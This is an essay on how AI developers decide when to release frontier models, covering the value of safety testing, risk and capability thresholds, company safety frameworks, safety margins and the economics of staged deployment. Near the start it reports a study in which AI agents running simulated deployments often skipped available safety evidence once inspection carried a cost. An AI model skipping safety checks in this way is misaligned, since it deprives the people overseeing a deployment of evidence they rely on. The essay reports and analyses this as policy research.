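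Decision-makers may also skip evidence that would be worth having. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put four AI models in charge of simulated deployments in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. Each model could inspect safety evidence or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and a halt scored 0. If every problem led to a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points more than deploying at once at a 10% chance of a problem, and 105 points more at a 70% chance. But raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

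The models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value, but their behaviour depended much more on how severe the problem could be and on the charge for inspection. In a selected set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and imposed no obligations, but a charge of 60 points cut the rate to between 18% and 72%. The experiment provides little evidence about human executives, but it is a good reason not to let an AI agent decide by itself which safety checks to skip.

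### Where the calculation breaks down

The first step of the procedure requires a list of possible results, and the payoffs require a list of possible harms. *Value of Information* calls this a "small world" assumption, meaning that the model of the decision is complete and unbiased. For a frontier AI system, the decision model is incomplete because it omits outcomes that nobody listed. It is also biased because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports and so over-represent events that attracted publicity.

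The calculation is biased against open-ended testing because it assigns a value to a test for a named flaw but none to a month of skilled people looking for anything strange, even though that month may be more likely to find the failure that matters. The developer can set aside a fixed amount of time for open-ended testing, but can't use the formula to decide how much.

The payoffs and the cost of testing must also be on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest converting everything into one unit. For example, the director of a clinic could measure both the benefit of a new drug and the cost of its trial in patients cured. They also assume that each unit counts equally. If the developer considers one loss of 1,000 worse than a hundred losses of 10, subtracting the cost of delay no longer gives the right answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* adds that ranking two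 tests by the most someone would pay for their information can give a different order than ranking them by the gain in expected utility, unless that person's utility function is linear or exponential.

Finally, conditions change during the delay. The developer may retrain the model, attackers may learn new methods, and a rival's release may change how much this one adds to the risk. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) used 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants to study how quickly test evidence becomes outdated. They estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from unexplained changes in the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen when the company updated the agent. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts. It also comes from a product in use, whose setting changes more than that of an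 unreleased model.

Changing payoffs can also favour waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies that adopt AI, not the developers that release it. In its model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting more valuable, because a company that waits can still decline to deploy. That uncertainty usually leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged. The worked test assumes fixed payoffs, so it leaves out any such benefit of waiting.

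### Published evidence on what testing costs and gains

There is little published evidence to put into the calculation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the more realistic evaluations as often slow and costly, especially those that need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power. Zhang and Esposito report that the interviewing agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over about five months of regular evaluation, and that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. They do not credit the evaluations with the improvement, because they had no comparable agent that went without them.

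They also prove that, in their model, evaluation has no value if the developer cannot base repairs on its results. The company evaluated the agent roughly every two weeks but recorded only three updates that changed the agent's behaviour in the same period. A developer that can't fix or withhold a model soon after a test indicates a problem benefits less from frequent testing.

Testing in steps can reduce the delay. *Sequential Decisions* analyses a case in which each observation either settles the question or reveals nothing. Suppose each observation takes a week and has an even chance of settling the question. A fixed plan of five observations takes five weeks, but stopping as soon as one settles the question takes 1.9 weeks on average, with the same chance of getting an answer. Real tests seldom prove a model sound, but a confirmed severe flaw can end the testing early.

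The cost of delay is usually the hardest number to estimate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, tries a range of values because the cost differs between companies and releases and can't be observed directly. A developer that is unsure of its own cost can calculate the value at which its decision would change. In the example, a four-week test that catches 80% of flaws is worth running if each week of delay costs less than 0.37 units. The developer then only has to judge whether a week costs more or less than that.

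## Setting thresholds for release

A developer can treat p, the disputed probability of a severe flaw, the same way as an uncertain cost of delay. The developer calculates the values of p at which its best option changes, and then only has to judge whether the model's p is above or below each one.

### Break-even probabilities

A break-even probability is the probability of harm at which two options are equally good. Suppose a release gains B if the model is sound and loses L if it is flawed, while holding is worth 0. The release breaks even when

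B × (1 − p) = L × p, which gives p = B ÷ (B + L).

For general release in the invented example, B is 10 and L is 1,000, so the break-even probability is 10 ÷ 1,010, or 0.99%. If general release and holding were the only options, the developer would release the model if the probability were below 0.99% and hold it if the probability were higher.

Adding staged release replaces this cut-off with two. Staging is worth 8 − 258p, which falls to 0 at p = 3.1%. General release is worth 10 − 1,010p, which equals the value of staging when 752p = 2, or p = 0.27%. General release is therefore best below 0.27%, staging between 0.27% and 3.1%, and holding above 3.1%.

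These cut-offs depend only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change them. Changing the harm or the benefit alone changes them substantially. In the table below, the 50 units lost during the stage stay fixed.

| Change to the example | General release is best below | Holding is best above | Single cut-off without staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 3.1% | 0.99% |
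| Full release of a flawed model loses 10,000, not 1,000 | 0.025% | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| Full release of a flawed model loses 100, not 1,000 | 6.3% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Benefits are ten times larger | 2.6% | 24% | 9.1% |
| Benefits are ten times smaller | 0.027% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

People who agree that p is 1% would hold the model if the loss is 10,000, release it in stages if the loss is 1,000, and release it to everyone if the loss is 100. A dispute about the size of the harm can therefore matter as much as one about its probability.

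The formula can also convert a threshold into the ratio of harm to benefit it implies. A company that refuses general release whenever p exceeds 0.1%, and has no option to stage the release, is acting as if the harm were 999 times as large as the benefit. Critics can debate whether that ratio is reasonable more easily than they can debate the percentage alone.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

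The cut-offs of 0.27% and 3.1% are risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Nobody can measure p directly, so developers and regulators also set thresholds on things they can measure.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and puts extra duties on their developers. Developers can easily count operations and forecast them before training starts, but the total is a poor measure of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out the models that need a closer look.

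A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. It is a better guide to danger than compute, and testers can check whether a model has reached it. But the harm a model causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the most principled of the three. A limit in deaths or dollars can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds set separately for each may allow far more risk from one than from the other. Fixing the limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that it is acceptable. And a risk threshold lets the developer choose its safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

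Estimates of risk are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates should inform these choices but not be the sole basis for any of them.

A risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, connects the two kinds of threshold. Suppose experts judge that a model able to pass a certain hacking test would have a 40% chance of causing severe harm if the company released it without safeguards. Safeguards would have to cut that probability about 13-fold to bring it below 3.1%, and about 150-fold to bring it below 0.27%. The company can then make passing the hacking test its capability threshold, and require a 13-fold reduction for a staged release and a 150-fold reduction for a general one. The 40% is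 still a judgement, but the company makes it once, early enough for outsiders to criticise it before a launch.

Koessler and colleagues found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

In 2024, three companies had published capability thresholds and regulators had not used any. By 2025, nine of the 12 company policies that the non-profit evaluator METR examined included them, according to Anterola and colleagues. Two American states have written a level of severity into law, and models have reached thresholds that were hypothetical in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear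 weapons, and from loss of control.

The estimates themselves are still too uncertain to overturn the 2024 advice, and Anterola and colleagues use theirs only to inform capability thresholds.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear safety

Older industries use numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

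A developer cannot copy these numbers directly, because each applies to a particular unit of exposure. If aircraft fly 100 million hours in a year, the aviation limit allows one such failure every ten years on average. If people use an AI model a billion times a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion uses would allow one every day.

The British system of two limits is easier to adopt. When a risk falls between the limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would let the operator stop as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

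Suppose the developer in the example is about to stage a model with p = 1%, and a further safeguard would reduce p to 0.5%. The safeguard would raise the value of staging by 258 × 0.005 = 1.29 units, so a developer maximising expected value would pay up to that much for it. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the reasonably-practicable test requires the developer to pay up to 3.87 units. The release would then still be worth 5.42 + 1.29 − 3.87 = 2.84 units, so the test makes the release less profitable but does not prevent it.

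The factor of three is an assumption. Critics of the test say that its wording is vague and that it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation. Its supporters value it because it pushes operators to keep reducing risk after they have met the legal limit. That would be useful for frontier AI, where a company that has just got under a threshold otherwise has little reason to reduce risk further.

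### Company thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. The company tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. It also requires such safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if it has no plan to release the model.

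In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses nearly the same wording for its top two cyber tiers. It also has tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

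Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- AI that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
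- AI that fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large research teams.

For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry standards are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other companies do not. At the fourth threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats. It recommends that companies across the industry also show that even their own chief executives could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

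Anthropic has no threshold for cyber ability. Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described a dangerous level of cyber ability but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but it has not committed in advance to a particular response to any result.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Anterola and colleagues compare with the others, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This is close to a risk threshold, whereas OpenAI's levels depend only on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's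 threshold, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

### Catastrophic risk in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold needs both a severity and an acceptable probability, but these laws set only the severity. A developer that estimates the chance of such a disaster at one in a million therefore faces the same category of risk as one that estimates it at one in a hundred.

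SB 53 also requires the damage to come from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $4 million each would do $4 billion of damage, but no single attack would come near the limit. Anterola and colleagues claim that a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year under public access. Because that is a yearly total, it does not show that the model poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

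Companies do not all use "catastrophic" in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic's scaling policy uses the word for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company covers the legal definitions in separate documents.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Until August 2026, OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

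Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's response was more selective. Its August 18 statement described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part.

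Under the new controls, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from its other networks. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together.

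By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

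OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough to release Astra, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In a test of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other filters and monitoring back up these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers would succeed. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

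The Critical threshold led to delays and stronger controls. It did not stop the release, which OpenAI's rules allowed once the safeguards were ready.

### Safety margins

A developer that waits until a test shows a dangerous ability may act too late, because the test may have understated the ability or the model may have improved since. A safety margin allows for both by requiring action at a lower score.

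Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80 on some test, and measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer can only choose between general release and holding, and reaching 80 counts as a severe flaw, it should release only when the chance of a true score of 80 or more is below 0.99%. For errors that follow a normal distribution, and with no other evidence about the model, this requires a measured score at least 2.33 standard deviations below 80:

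80 − 2.33 × 3 = 73.

The usual 95% confidence level would allow release at scores up to about 75, where the chance of danger is 5%, five times what the payoffs justify.

The second part of the margin covers progress between tests. Further training can improve a model, and so can better tools and prompts after its release. If scores rise by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, the margin needs another 6 points, which lowers the trigger to 67. If the developer tests every six months, the trigger drops to 61.

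In 2024 Anthropic faced both parts of this problem. Its policy then included a margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of training, but Anthropic (2026) reports that the tests in one field were not designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testers do worse at drawing out a model's abilities. That is a sensible reason, but the longer interval requires a larger margin (6 points larger in the example).

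The calculation also assumes that measured scores are as likely to be too high as too low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get better performance from the model. If such methods typically add 4 points, the trigger should fall by another 4 points.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, calls for a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In its framework, written partly to satisfy the code, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" margins but doesn't give their size. The framework's one example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra.

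A margin holds back some models that are safe. The developer should also avoid adding the same caution twice. If its estimate of p is already an average that includes the pessimists' figures, it can compare that estimate with 3.1% without adding a margin.

### Disputes when a model nears a threshold

Much of the wording in these thresholds is vague. Companies have to decide what counts as "severe scale", "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimise", usually when they have a valuable model ready to release. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It accepts that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, and so pays less attention than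 usual to its exact wording.

Vague wording is defensible when nobody knows which measurement will matter, and companies can tighten it later. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers. It chose the first meaning and defined a doubling as two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. If models had been improving ninefold a year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

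Precise wording can also cause difficulty, because a small measurement error can decide whether a threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. With a ninefold baseline, that is a 76-fold yearly improvement, and the threshold was 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not.

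When p is close to a break-even threshold, the two options are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. If p is 3.3% and the developer stages the model because it believes p is 3.0%, it does only 0.5 units worse than by holding. If p is 5% and the developer makes a general release because it believes p is 0.1%, it does 40.5 units worse. Developers should therefore worry more about large errors in their estimates of p than about small ones.

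Late measurements are harder to excuse. Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 10 it declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, without waiting for proof from current ones. This avoids the delay, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential. Zinner notes that the filing omits the models' names and the amount of acceleration the company expects.

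Thresholds also give developers an incentive to underestimate risk. A developer whose honest estimate of p is 3.5% needs to lower it by only half a percentage point to move from holding to staging. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit strengthens this incentive, because the company can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable. Capability tests have the same weakness, since a test done with little effort produces a low score. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect on the results was probably small.

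One remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed until good tests rule it out, so that weak tests work against the developer. Another is outside review. METR concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, which it could do because it had access to the unredacted version. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers models past the research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk, but the trust that helps oversee the company can request one at any time.

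The most serious complaint is that companies rewrite thresholds that become inconvenient. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with separate plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. thezvi argues that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused alone, less careful rivals could set the pace.

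Anthropic can still choose to slow down. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals too, and no company could revise it alone.

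Some revision is unavoidable because companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen the models they describe. In August, OpenAI added controls while announcing a rewrite, which is quite different from removing a commitment. A developer that wants people to trust its thresholds can apply looser ones only to models it has not yet tested, and publish what the old version would have required.

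## Why staged deployment can be better than releasing or waiting

Break-even thresholds compare the options as if the developer could choose only once. Usually it can choose again later, when it knows more, and some first choices leave more options open than others.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out what this freedom is worth. Arrow and Fisher considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits can still build next year, but the land can't be restored after building. If the owner expects to learn more in the meantime, simply comparing today's expected gains and losses makes building look too attractive, even to an owner who doesn't mind taking risks. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

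Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model has a 0.5% chance of having a severe flaw. Publishing gains 10 units if the model is sound and loses 1,000 if it has the flaw. Waiting a few months would certainly reveal any flaw but would reduce the benefit by 1 unit.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 |
| Wait, then publish whatever happens | 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 3.96 |
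| Wait, then publish only if no flaw appears | 0.995 × 9 = 8.96 |

A developer that overlooks its ability to change its mind compares only the first two plans and publishes now. The third plan is worth 5 units more than the second, and this difference is the option value of waiting.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and that any flaw would show up in use after doing 50 units of damage. Releasing at once is then worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 50 = 9.70 units, which is more than waiting. The model is just as likely to be flawed as before, but the developer can withdraw it before most of the damage is done.

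Staged deployment has option value only if the developer will learn something from it and is prepared to act on it. In a review of research on investment timing, Tewari notes that a series of decisions counts as an option only when the decision-maker has a credible right to stop, a limited loss and a real choice to make later. A company that has promised its investors a full launch in June has no such option, even if it calls its April release a trial.

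### What a stage has to teach

In the invented release decision, let c be the probability that the developer catches a severe flaw during the stage, so far assumed to be 80%. If p is 1%, staged release is worth

0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × [50 + 1,000 × (1 − c)] = 10c − 2.58.

Holding is worth 0 and general release is worth −0.10, so staging is the best choice only if it is worth more than 0, which requires c to be above about 26%. The assumed 80% is well above that threshold, but the threshold changes with p.

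| Probability of a severe flaw | Best choice without staging | Staging is best if the stage catches a flaw with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | General release | Never best, even with a perfect stage |
| 0.5% | General release | 45% |
| 1% | Hold | 26% |
| 2% | Hold | 66% |
| 5% | Hold | 90% |

The requirement is lowest near p = 1%, where general release and holding are almost equally good. Further from that point, one option is already fairly clearly better, so a stage is worthwhile only if it is very informative.

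If the developer learns nothing from a stage, staging is worse than immediate release whether or not the model is flawed. The developer gains 8 units instead of 10 if the model is sound, and loses 1,050 instead of 1,000 if it is flawed. Staging makes a release safer only if the developer finds flaws along the way and withdraws the model when it does. If managers acted on only half the flaws they found, c would fall from 80% to 40% and the value of staging would fall from 5.42 units to 1.42.

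The developer might learn as much by testing the model in the laboratory for as long as the stage would have lasted, then making a general release if it finds nothing. Nobody can use the model in the meantime, so assume that a sound model then gains 7 units. At p = 1%, waiting beats staging only if the laboratory has more than about an 85% chance of catching a flaw. If it catches only half of them, waiting is worth 1.93 units. The choice between staging and waiting therefore depends largely on where flaws show up. Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about this.

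### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

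In their model, society learns simply because time passes. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every quiet year is a little reassuring and multiplies the odds of a disaster by e^(−λ). With an invented starting probability of 10% and λ = 0.2, the probability falls to 3.9% after five quiet years and to 1.5% after ten. A sector should adopt the technology once

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss if it is stuck,

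where μ is the current probability of a disaster ever happening and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be 0, and each would adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Because some cannot, society should start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as μ falls. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

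Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. This happens when a disaster would do great damage, and the damage would increase with the technology's power. Faster improvement then raises the possible losses. It also makes the future gains so large that the loss from a short delay is small in comparison.

Private companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If that is impractical, a regulator can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

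The weak point is the assumption that people learn about harm at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification because society can recognise many kinds of misuse before adoption is widespread. That is plausible for phishing or forged images, but less so for failures like those OpenAI found only by using its long-running model.

### Learning through use

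Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society learns about AI's harms by adopting it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that society discovers this in the first period equals the rate of adoption. Society therefore learns nothing if there is no adoption, and finds out for certain whether AI is harmful if adoption is full.

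An invented case shows what follows. Suppose full adoption gains 1 unit per period, does 5 units of damage per period if the technology is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. If society can reverse its decision, it will stop after discovering harm, and otherwise it will enjoy a safe gain of 1 in the second period. If it values the second period at 90% of the first, full adoption is worth

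−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.13.

It should therefore adopt a technology that it expects to do net harm at first, because it has no other way of finding out.

If society cannot reverse adoption, it should stay out altogether at a 30% chance of harm. At 21%, where the expected loss in the first period is small, it should adopt at just under half the full rate, since it can expand later if no harm appears. Gans compares the best first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if no learning were possible:

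| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster if the planner expects a net harm but not too large a one |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; otherwise no change |

Gans thinks laboratory learning works well where real use resembles the test, as it does for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and have much wider effects once everyone uses it. Both points apply to frontier models. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but they can only guess how criminals will organise themselves to use it.

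Spending to limit harm also affects the case for learning through use. Better cyber defences reduce the harm done while learning, but they also reduce what society gains by learning, because there is less harm to avoid. In Gans's model, the second effect is larger when adoption is reversible, so a planner with strong defences has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

### A limited release followed by a decision

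In Gans's model, releasing a system to 1% of users gives only a 1% chance of discovering harm, which is a poor argument for small stages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users teach the most. The chance of obtaining useful information from a test is

(number of test users ÷ κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that would guarantee it and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing the information.

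The regulator's best policy is then to allow full release immediately if the expected harm is small enough. Otherwise, the regulator should permit a test on a limited number of people, and afterwards either approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The test should be larger when the information from it is likely to be valuable later, and smaller when each additional user adds more expected harm.

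Left to themselves, developers would release too widely in the first period, because they bear only part of the harm and tend to underestimate it. Taxes on harm do not fully correct this, because a developer that underestimates the harm expects to owe little, and a regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs to adjust the tax for them. A limit on the number of users works regardless of what the developer believes.

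In the paper's first version, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) had instead found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and that combining testing with legal liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, they make approval depend on the test results and find that this achieves the best outcome. Because the result changed with the details of the model, the general case for a limited first release is more secure than the case for any particular legal instrument.

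Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the work, people thought it implausible that a company would restrict a release in order to learn about risks to society. They now cite a real example, Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of partners in April 2026.

Guerreiro and colleagues' case for testing disappears if the release is irreversible. The regulator then allows systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbids the rest. This result is harsher than Gans's because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that an irreversible release leaves no later decision to make, whereas Gans lets society add more users in the second period. Their assumption is more realistic for downloadable weights, because the developer cannot hold back a second group of users once the first group is free to share the files.

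### Speed limits

In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Scaling up and waiting both generate information, but scaling up risks locking in something dangerous, and waiting postpones the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also interact, for instance when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used the technology for a long time.

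The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. It also cares less than society about harm, or gains more from success, and the regulator does not know by how much. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee across everything the developer might know or prefer.

That rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far it would scale up if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing and can scale up as it likes. The cap might be 1% of full public exposure in the first month and 10% in the second, then stay at 10% in the third if the regulator received bad news.

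The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the path the regulator would have chosen itself, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the cap guarantees at least as much as that path. A developer that always scales up to the cap follows the regulator's path exactly. One that stays below the cap must expect to gain by going slower, perhaps because it has found a problem or is waiting for news. Since the developer is less cautious than society, a slowdown that benefits the developer also benefits society.

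Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model had already produced a hard cap, but the developer in that model learned only by scaling up, so time played no part. When the developer can also learn by waiting, the cap has to depend on time, limiting how far the developer may scale up by each date.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would keep to its own rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other available rule is at least as good in every case and better in some. Several rules share the best worst-case guarantee, including some that reward the developer for moving closer to the cap. The regulator would later want to drop such a reward, because society benefits when a developer stops early after bad news. Of the rules with the best guarantee, only the plain speed limit is time-consistent. Time consistency matters because a regulator often cannot bind its successors,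 and a developer that expects the rule to change will try to influence the change.

The result depends on the assumption that deployment cannot be reversed. Slowing down this month lets the developer stop next month at a low level of exposure, which it could not do after scaling up. A model on the developer's own servers fits this assumption only partly, because the developer can reduce access to it but cannot undo harm already done. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how tight a limit should be, and their theorem does not help a regulator enforce one.

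### Risk ceilings and development deadlines

Waiting can itself be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger in a model of how fast an AI company should advance. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up with every month of operation. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the company advances. The danger per month is

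[state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance] × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of knowledge from safety research. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months. Total step hazard stays the same and total state hazard grows, so going slower reduces the overall risk only if the company uses the time to increase S. In one of Gan's examples, limits on research stretch an 18-month advance to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower path raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

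Stopping early is an exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the company's computing power keeps growing and the company later passes through the dangerous levels of ability more quickly. This assumes that step hazard rises no faster than speed. If a sudden rush through those levels is especially dangerous, the pause could raise the probability instead.

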